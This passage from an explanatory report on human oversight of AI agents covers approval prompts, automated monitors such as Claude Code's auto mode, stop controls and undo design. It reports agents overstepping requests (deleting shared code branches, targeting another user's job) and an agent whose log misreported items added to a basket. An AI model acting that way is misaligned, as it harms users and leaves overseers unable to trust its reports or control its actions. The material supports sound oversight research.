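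Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Choosing those cases by the model's confidence may not work, because Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. In their study, the model was wrong and unaided people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

A bank could instead ask for a first answer when the stakes are high, or when the officer has information the model lacks, such as the hospital letter. She would then have to weigh the letter before she saw the recommendation. The bank could also ask for first answers on a random sample of applications, to learn how often its officers would have disagreed with the model.

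### Revising too readily or too rarely

A correct first answer does not help if the reviewer then abandons it. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people read testimony about defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the 74 people who judged the case first, 49 were right before they saw the assessment but only 32 afterwards. Another 32 settled on "medium", perhaps as a compromise, and only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer. Of the 76 people who saw the assessment first, 26 were right, which was not significantly worse than the final result for those who judged first.

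The radiologists who answered first had the opposite problem. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a finished analysis takes effort and that people tend to defend decisions they have already made. People may also regret a reversal more if it turns out badly. Sticking with the first answer is a particular risk when an experienced reviewer has to reconsider many small judgments and the AI gives no reason for disagreeing.

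The doctors were more willing to revise their answers. After they consulted the chatbot, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The chatbot was designed to list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and to criticise both sets of answers, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. That may explain why the doctors were more willing to revise, although the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

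Another option is to have somebody else settle disagreements. In some breast screening programmes, two readers judge each mammogram and conflicting opinions go to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of human readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. A bank could similarly send disputed loans to a second officer without saying which answer came from the model.

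## Asking for approval before an action is carried out

A second officer's verdict changes nothing for the customer until somebody sends a letter or moves money. Suppose the bank approves the $15,000 loan and leaves the rest of the work to an agent, which has to mark the application as approved, email the acceptance letter and pay the money into the customer's account. The bank can make the agent get the loan officer's approval before it does any of this. The software then goes through four stages:

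1. It prepares the action without carrying it out.
2. It shows the officer a preview.
3. It waits for her answer.
4. It carries out the action if she approves, and drops or revises it if she refuses.

The rule for the third stage determines what happens to the payment if the officer doesn't respond. Under management by consent, the payment waits for her answer, but under management by exception it might go out at five o'clock unless she objects.

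### What a preview has to show

A prompt that reads "Complete the loan?" gives the officer almost nothing to check. A useful preview would show the amount, the account number, the account holder's name and the full text of the letter, and would mark any actions the bank cannot reverse. Programmers already have a preview like this, called a diff, which shows the lines an edit would add and remove. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, counts the diff that a user sees before accepting a coding agent's changes as a form of error prevention, because it helps the user foresee the consequences.

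The preview has to name the exact target because agents guess at details people leave out of their requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old working versions of some code), and it issued a command to delete versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. In both cases, a prompt that only repeated the user's request would have looked fine. The loan agent could make the same mistake with two customers who share a surname.

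The text of a command also does not always show what the command does. If an agent writes a program to a file and then asks permission to run it, the prompt may contain little more than the file's name. Anthropic's automated check, which can replace a human approver, examines the program itself and treats a chain of linked commands as one action. A preview for people should likewise cover the program's contents and the chain as a whole, in words they can follow.

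An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for a preview. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered a pizza and side dishes through an agent. The agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. It would have been better to show the basket itself.

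### If the situation changes before the action

The officer opens the preview at 10:00 and approves the payment at 10:20. In between, a colleague discovers that the second payslip belongs to somebody else and changes the customer's recorded monthly income from $3,500 to $2,400. The agent is about to pay out a loan that the officer approved using the old figure.

Software can prevent this by storing the facts behind the preview and comparing them with the current record just before it acts. If the income, amount or account has changed, the software cancels the approval and shows a new preview with the difference marked. The comparison should cover only facts that matter to the decision, so that correcting a phone number, for example, doesn't force the officer to approve the same payment again. In a related safeguard described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),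 the automated check receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard a programmer's recent changes, so it can identify what would be lost.

The situation has more time to change during a long task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The user has to accept a plan before work starts. If the plan stops working, the system writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. This may happen often, since the system had to replan in 52.9% of a set of web puzzles when it worked without a user.

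A long delay between approval and action also makes a mistaken approval harder to notice. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, points out that navigation data entered before take-off may not affect the aircraft until hours later. By then the pilots may have forgotten what they entered, or a relief crew may have taken over. A bank that lets officers approve next month's payments should show the officers those payments again shortly before the money leaves.

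### One action, a batch or a plan

Approving a single action, such as the payment, is precise, but an agent that needs approval for every action will interrupt the officer constantly. Approving a batch, such as 200 acceptance letters, saves time, but she may miss one bad letter among 199 good ones. The screen can reduce this risk by listing unusual letters first and letting her remove some without refusing the rest.

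People approve a plan before the agent starts, when many details are still unknown. The officer can see that the agent will pay the customer, but not which account it will choose. A standing permission, such as "don't ask again", goes further and covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

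Treating a broad approval as consent to a specific action causes trouble. Anthropic found that its automated check made this error. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) might not intend it to overwrite the project's shared history. In most of the wrongly allowed dangerous actions that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for consent. The bank could record the limits of each approval, including the payment, account, amount and an expiry at the end of the day.

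### What pilots wanted and what they missed

Aviation researchers studied approval of automated actions long before coding agents existed. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only after the pilot approves, most often because it kept them in control. They shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or considered the task less critical. Of the respondents, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

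Letting actions go ahead without approval is reasonable if holding them would cost more than the mistakes that review would prevent. For example, a bank officer may be too busy to review 100 proposed actions, one of which is wrong. Holding them until she is free costs the bank $5 each, or $500 in total. If she is certain to catch the wrong action, holding them is worthwhile if that action would cost the bank $1,000, but not if it would cost $200.

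The calculation depends on her catching the error. Pilots often failed to do this in an experiment by Olson and Sarter (2001), reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions about matters such as altitude and route), and the pilots had to decide whether to allow the actions the aircraft's automated systems proposed. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

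*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automated system does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

Pilots were especially poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure made detection worse. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the systems and to pilots' difficulty predicting what the systems would do.

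People can easily miss an action that a system adds to the one they requested. When a pilot selects a different runway on a 757, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow those restrictions. Olson explains that pilots tend to check that the system has done what they asked. Once they see the correct runway, they have no reason to look for a deletion they did not request.

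Nearly 25% of pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson blames a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers, and recommends graphics where a pilot would otherwise have to combine several figures, such as those describing the path of a descent.

Pilots whose system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly. A one-click approval that fills in every field for the loan officer could have a similar effect, since she would no longer need to read the account number to type it.

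In a doctoral thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to poor detection, so more trust in the automation was not the cause. Telling pilots to distrust the automation might therefore not have helped. Asking a second person to approve may not help much either. In research Olson cites, the second crew member caught relatively few errors because both pilots understood the situation similarly.

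### Stepping in too early or too late

Under management by exception, a supervisor has to decide when to step in instead of checking every proposal. Dekker and Woods examined this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* in 1999, when planners hoped to let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers handle only the exceptions. They asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher to work through imagined incidents under the proposed rules.

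In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio while two streams of traffic were crossing. The pilot had just reported starting a climb, and the aircraft's altitude transmitter had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would try to land.

One controller suggested taking control of every incoming aircraft. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre in advance, the controllers would have too many messages to handle. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would be too vague, because they could not tell pilots where the silent aircraft was going. Having run out of options, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

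Dekker and Woods describe an air traffic controller's decision about when to step in as a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem and does not know which aircraft it will affect, so the intervention has to be broad, disrupts traffic and is hard to justify. Waiting gives the controller more certainty but less time to act, and the controller may take over in the middle of a worsening situation.

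Experience may not teach a controller when to intervene, because nobody finds out whether an early intervention prevented a collision. A controller who intervenes late may be frightened by a near miss and start stepping in early again.

With an automatic alarm, somebody makes the same decision in advance by setting the level at which it goes off. Dekker and Woods argue that such alarms usually come too early or too late. They prefer a system that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that a supervisor can investigate before it fails. Their study was exploratory, with a small group, static radar pictures and no time limit. It describes the dilemma well but does not measure how often controllers would get the timing wrong.

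A loan officer supervising an AI agent can usually pause it without endangering anyone, but she still has to decide when to pause it. If the agent opens an unexpected file, it may be correcting an error or about to make one. If she waits until it prepares the payment, she will have more evidence but also more of its work to check.

### A test of approval prompts

Anthropic ran a much larger test of management by consent with Claude Code. The agent used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, which could mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

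In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, which uses a language model to check an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous.

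The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they were not much use as a backup.

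Testers also did worse later in a session. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands near the start and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the beginning, but the drop is large enough that fatigue or habit probably contributed.

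These results are strong evidence that people can overlook an obviously dangerous prompt, but the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer might read more carefully when the command could destroy a customer's database. But the testers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in reducing interruptions. It chose clearly dangerous commands, which an automated check may catch more easily than ambiguous ones.

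Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, or how often auto mode would have blocked safe commands in the same sessions. Without those figures, readers cannot calculate sensitivity or tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything.

In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These 52 actions are probably more like everyday mistakes than the commands in the August study are, but the sample is small.

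Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work they did.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless users had already chosen another setting. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the earlier bank example, if officers caught only 13.6% of wrong actions, holding 100 actions would cost $500 and prevent a $1,000 loss about one time in seven, an average of $136 in losses avoided.

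### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer can approve the other 999 without reading them, which is faster and does no harm. After a while, the developer may see the approval prompt as a delay to click through rather than a question to answer.

Asking for approval too often can lead users to turn the requests off, leaving no human review at all. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used a setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

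A system can require approval only for actions with serious consequences. Mozannar and colleagues had developers sort each type of action in Magentic-UI into one of three groups. The agent can scroll a page without approval, because scrolling can always be undone. It always needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button might be harmless or might buy something, so a language model evaluates each click to determine whether it needs approval.

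Suppose the loan agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous, and a filter sends the officer 20 of them, including the dangerous one. The share of prompts she should refuse rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20, and she has more time for each. But she depends on the filter, because she will never see a dangerous action that it classifies as safe.

Twelve employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI for an hour. Six thought it did not need approval to add an item to a shopping basket, because they could easily remove the item. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary so that nothing important happened without their approval. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had asked for the change themselves.

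Four of them also wanted the prompts to offer a third option besides approving and refusing, and two wanted the agent to ask several questions at once. A third option could help the loan officer, who may want to correct the account number without cancelling the payment. These are the opinions of people who were new to the system, and Mozannar and colleagues did not measure whether fewer or better prompts kept people's attention over a long session.

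The bank could measure this by occasionally showing officers a dangerous request that the software would not carry out even if they approved it. Officers who knew about these tests might also read requests more carefully, although they would soon resent frequent tests.

### Approving plans and approving steps

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more critically. That is likely, because a plan usually appears once, when the user is already thinking about the task, whereas permission prompts repeatedly interrupt the work.

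However, people may reject a safe plan because it doesn't match their preferences, such as wanting to buy from a particular shop. Seven of the 12 Magentic-UI participants edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. The 39% figure shows that people use the chance to change plans, but not that they are good at finding errors in them.

A sound plan can also lead to a bad result. In the same Magentic-UI sessions, reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit each plan, approve important actions and take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna appetizers and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass.

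Most of the wrong recipe lists occurred because the agent did not scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. The plan to find all the tuna appetizers was correct, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. In aviation terms, this was an implementation conflict. Checking the plan works better for finding goal conflicts, such as a search for the wrong kind of recipe.

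Some participants noticed a problem but did not intervene. One saw that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website but trusted it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. That may be sensible when planning dinner, but an officer checking a list of payments could not accept a missing customer.

Approving one step at a time lets people inspect what the agent has produced before it continues. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for scientists that puts an editable plan inside a document. Each step belongs to either the agent or the researcher, and the researcher can run the steps one by one, change an intermediate result, or rerun a step. For example, the researcher can remove irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises them.

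Sixteen researchers spent about 25 minutes with Cocoa and about 25 minutes with an ordinary chat interface. They edited 28 of Cocoa's 86 completed steps (33%) and changed who was responsible for 15 (17%). They spent less time passively inspecting output with Cocoa than with chat (34% of the session compared with 54%) and more time changing results or doing steps themselves (15% compared with 3%). They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, and about as easy to use.

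Participants in the study by Feng and colleagues did not find the system's output significantly more useful, and the researchers did not measure how many errors people caught. The study therefore shows that approving steps gives people more control, but not that it leads to better results. Several participants stopped between steps because a bad list of papers would waste all the work that followed. Others let the whole plan run and checked it as it went, because waiting for their approval would have slowed the agent down.

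Seven of the researchers later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They had given nearly everything to the agent in the laboratory, partly out of curiosity, but in their own work they kept more steps for themselves, such as running experiments, developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. Short laboratory tests may therefore underestimate how much of a task people want to control when the result matters to them.

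Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's involvement during an agent's work significantly improved the agent's performance but required considerable mental effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite evidence that involving people in planning did not give them an appropriate level of trust in the agent.

The person's knowledge probably matters as much as when the agent asks. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written solution method for each task, commented on plans and answered the agent's requests for help. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the simulated user answering questions outright, which it did in 18% of tasks when the agent gave no final answer. A real user without the solution would probably add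 less.

Better displays of an agent's steps have had mixed results. In a second study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

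The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident (by 0.85 standard deviations) that the agent was right. These estimates are imprecise because the group was so small, but a clear list of assumptions evidently does not guarantee that anyone will question them.

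For the loan agent, the bank could combine the two kinds of approval. The officer would approve the plan at the start, when she can easily change what the agent is trying to do. The agent would pause for approval after recording the income, because the later steps all depend on that figure, and again before the payment, because the money may be hard to recover. It would not need approval to open a file or draft a letter.

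### Stopping an agent partway

A person who has approved a plan may still need to stop the agent while it works. Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent at any point and take control of its browser, and reminds them to tell the agent about anything they change. Cohoon traces the stop button to a 1990 usability principle that software should have "clearly marked exits".

The control has to take effect when the person uses it. In April 1994, the co-pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew kept trying to land, but the autopilot worked against them and was not designed to let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. According to Olson, the pilots could not work out what the system was doing or that they needed to disconnect it.

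Redirecting an agent is often harder than stopping it. More than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Some Magentic-UI users had similar trouble when they changed a plan midway and the agent did not adapt. Four users wanted to correct an earlier step and run the task again from there.

An interface with a stop button also needs to show what the agent had done by the time it stopped. If the officer stops the agent halfway through sending 200 acceptance letters, the screen should list the letters it had sent, the ones it had not, and any it was still sending when she pressed the button.

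## Undoing a decision or action

If the officer stops the agent after it has sent 120 of the 200 acceptance letters, she can hold back the other 80 but cannot recall the 120. Reversing completed actions requires undo, a function that returns a system to an earlier state. Undo is harder to design than it looks even in word processors, which have offered it for decades, and harder still for an agent that sends emails and moves money.

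### Three lists behind the undo button

In 1984 Archer, Conway and Schneider published a model that still describes most undo systems. It uses three lists:

- The user history contains everything the person has done, including each use of undo and redo.
- The active script contains the commands that currently count, which together produce what is on the screen.
- The pending script contains the commands that undo has removed and redo can bring back.

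Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, trace the model through a short example, in which somebody types two words, presses undo and then presses redo:

| Action | User history | Active script | Pending script | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | type hi | type hi | empty | hi |
| Type "everybody" | type hi, type everybody | type hi, type everybody | empty | hi everybody |
| Undo | type hi, type everybody, undo | type hi | type everybody | hi |
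| Redo | type hi, type everybody, undo, redo | type hi, type everybody | empty | hi everybody |

The screen shows "hi" after the first action and again after the undo, but the program's state differs. After the undo, the pending script holds a word that redo can restore, whereas after the first action it is empty and redo would do nothing.

### Why undo cannot cancel everything

Two rules for undo seem obvious:

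1. Any command followed by undo has the same effect as doing nothing.
2. Undo followed by undo also has the same effect as doing nothing.

Mancini and colleagues report a short proof that a system can obey both rules only if it has at most two states. Suppose the system is in state S, command a would take it to state A, and command b would take it to state B.

- By rule 1, a followed by undo returns the system to S, and so does b followed by undo.
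- Now press undo once more. After a, undo, undo, rule 2 cancels the two undos, so the system must be in state A.
- By the same reasoning, after b, undo, undo, it must be in state B.
- But in both cases the person pressed the last undo in state S, and the same command in the same state can lead to only one result. A and B must therefore be the same state.

Since a and b could be any commands, every command has the same effect in S. Undo is a command, so every command does what undo does, which is to switch between two states. A lamp with a single on-off button satisfies both rules, but a word processor can't because it has more than two states.

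The text editor vi and Word 5 both break Rule 1, though they can look like counterexamples because a second press of undo brings back whatever the first press removed, and the document seems to follow both rules. The full state of each program also includes the history it stores to make undo work, which the user can't see. When a user types a word and undoes it, the word stays in that history, ready for the next press, so the program has not returned to its earlier state.

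The same undo button can do different things on screens that look identical. Depending on the program, a second press may reverse an earlier command, restore what the first press removed, or do nothing. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts. A screen can name the change next to the button, for example "Undo: income from $2,400 to $3,500", so that people don't have to guess.

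Users can also be confused about how much one undo step reverses. If an agent fills in 40 fields of a loan application, the officer may think of that as one action, while the software has stored 40. Pressing undo once would then leave 39 of the agent's entries in place. The officer needs to be able to reverse either the whole task or a single field.

Mancini and colleagues also distinguish between undo as a system function and undo as a person's intention. A loan officer who wants the old income back can press undo or type the old figure. In *Undo and History*, Dix suggests that designers concentrate on supporting the actions people take to undo things themselves. On the loan screen, displaying the previous value next to the new one might be enough.

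### Undoing one action among many

A mistake is often not the last thing that happened. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, compare four established kinds of undo. Suppose the actions so far are A, B, C, D and E:

| Kind of undo | What the user can do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Undo E | Cannot go on to undo D |
| Linear | Undo E and D, do something new (F), then redo D | Cannot get back to the original sequence without repeating some actions by hand |
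| Undo, skip, redo | Undo E and D, do F, and still return to the original sequence, which the software keeps on a separate branch | To remove B, the user has to undo everything after it and redo the rest |
| History | Undo E by adding a reversing action to the end of the list, which the user can later undo too | To reach B, the user has to undo everything after it |

None of these suits a document that several people are editing. In Prakash and Knister's example, Ann and her colleagues make changes in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, B3. The A changes are Ann's. When she presses undo, she expects to reverse A2, but ordinary undo would reverse B3, a colleague's change that she may not have seen.

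Selective undo lets a user reverse one action and leave the rest. The software labels each action with who took it, and can also label it with the time or the part of the document it changed. This is close to what a loan officer needs when she and an AI agent work on the same file, because she may want to remove one of the agent's entries without losing her own.

The software can't undo an earlier action simply by running it backwards, because later actions may have moved what it changed. Suppose one person inserts an x as the fourth character of "abcd", making "abcxd", and another then inserts a y at the start, making "yabcxd". To undo the x, the software has to delete the fifth character, because the fourth is now the c.

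Later actions may also depend on the one the user wants to undo. Prakash and Knister describe a circle of size 6. One command doubles its size to 12, and another sets it to 4. If the software undoes the doubling by halving the current size, the circle ends up at 2, a size it never had before. If the user then undoes the second command, the size returns to 12. If the user had undone the two commands in the opposite order, the circle would have returned to 6.

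Their solution is to detect such dependencies and refuse to undo an action until the user has undone the later actions that depend on it. A loan file has many such dependencies. If the officer undoes only the income that the agent recorded, the file still contains an affordability figure calculated from that income. The screen should show her which later steps used the income and offer to undo or recalculate them together.

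### When an agent can restore what it changed

An agent may also change things outside the program that offers undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent doing the undo already has the authority to write that state back, without help from anyone else.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

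An audit log might show the officer that the income used to be $2,400, but she can't restore that value if only a supervisor can edit the field. Sending the acceptance letter can't be undone once the customer has read it.

A description of what changed is no substitute for a full record. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested ways to restore an agent's old behaviour after its instructions had been changed. Reinstalling a saved copy of the old instructions worked. When a model wrote an undo without seeing the old instructions, the agent behaved noticeably differently from the original. Its agreement with the original was about 0.16 lower than after reinstalling the saved copy, on a scale where repeated runs of the unchanged agent scored between 0.95 and 0.98. The paper tested only three such undos, all similarly worded, but the result is what one would expect if the missing details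 mattered.

Waghmare and Sufi use the requirements to sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes. The examples in this table apply their definitions to the loan agent:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a payslip | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Changing the income field after saving the old value | Act, then tell the person |
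| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a property valuation that the bank can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying money that only the recipient's bank can return | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer's records to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

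Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. If a bank charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the balance is right again, but the statement shows three transactions and the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility and severity separately. A compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, while an irreversible one, such as sending a routine, accurate email, may do none.

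With help from AI, they drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labeled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These labels are provisional. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, but the reviewer placed only two tools in that class.

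Some of the disagreement was about which effects to count as part of an action. If a change to a shared file automatically notifies a colleague, the draft classifies the change by whether the agent can restore the file, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class. A bank using such labels would have to decide which effects count in its own systems before it could let an agent act on them.

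A tool's name may not be enough to classify it as reversible or irreversible either, because whether an action can be undone can depend on the browser and the type of text box. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing half-written text and then tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It did not recover text from a rich-text editor in any of the three.

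### Undo that erases somebody else's work

Even with a perfect record of the earlier state, restoring it can do damage, because other people may have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had an edit made by software stand in for an agent's mistake and tested three ways of undoing it in a text file:

- A snapshot restore replaces the whole file with a copy saved before the agent's edit.
- A guarded restore does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since.
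- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

They ran each method on four versions of the file in each situation. All four gave the same result every time:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Snapshot restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
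| Somebody edited another paragraph | Erased the later work | Stopped and left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| Somebody edited the same line | Erased the later work | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

A test that checked only whether the file matched its starting state would have given the snapshot a perfect score, even when it destroyed a colleague's work. The same thing happened in a database when the agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted.

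An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. Programmers use Git to save successive versions of their files, and each saved version is called a commit. In one test, the agent made a commit and a contributor then made another. An undo command that went back one step removed the contributor's commit from the current branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk.

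A conditional undo avoids some of these problems by restoring the old value only if the agent's value is still there. In the database tests, it restored the old value when nobody had since changed that row, even if somebody had edited a different one. When somebody had changed the same row, it did nothing. If the loan agent records an income of $2,400 and the officer corrects it to $3,500, a conditional undo of the agent's entry will leave the correction in place.

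These were small tests on artificial data, and the changes always came one after another. The tests show that undo can fail in these ways, but not how often it does. The file results are still a good reason for an undo screen to show what else has changed since the agent acted and to let a person settle any conflict.

### Snapshots in a coding agent

Coding agents mostly change files on the user's own computer, which makes their actions relatively easy to undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how the open-source agent OpenDev handles undo.

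OpenDev logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes with its own editing tools, along with the file's previous contents. To undo the latest operation, it deletes the file if the agent created it, or restores the previous contents if the agent changed or deleted it. It keeps the latest 50 operations in memory.

This log misses indirect changes to files. If the agent runs a command to install a software package, the installer may change other files, and the log won't have their previous contents. OpenDev therefore also keeps a hidden Git repository, separate from the programmer's own, where it saves a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files. The undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores the ones that differ, whatever changed them.

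Restoring a snapshot undoes more of the agent's mistakes, but it would also erase any edits the programmer has made to the restored files since the snapshot, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A preview of the files about to change would let the programmer exclude the ones they had edited.

Snapshots also leave out files that Git is set to ignore and anything outside the project folder. If the agent has uploaded a file or deleted a record from a remote database, restoring the folder doesn't undo either action, just as returning to an old model in GAM Changer doesn't change past decisions. The undo message "all changes reversed" would then be false, and "12 files restored; 1 upload not reversed" would be more useful.

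Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any form of rollback, which means returning to an earlier saved state.

Even the 27 is generous, because it combines three different abilities: rolling back a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer still. Their collection covers selected research and related work, so the count doesn't show how many commercial products offer undo.

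### Whether people notice in time

Undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be reversed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give reason to doubt that people will notice the mistakes that matter most. They used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as going beyond the task, ignoring an instruction or reporting work the agent had not done. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each showing one kind of failure, and rate how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

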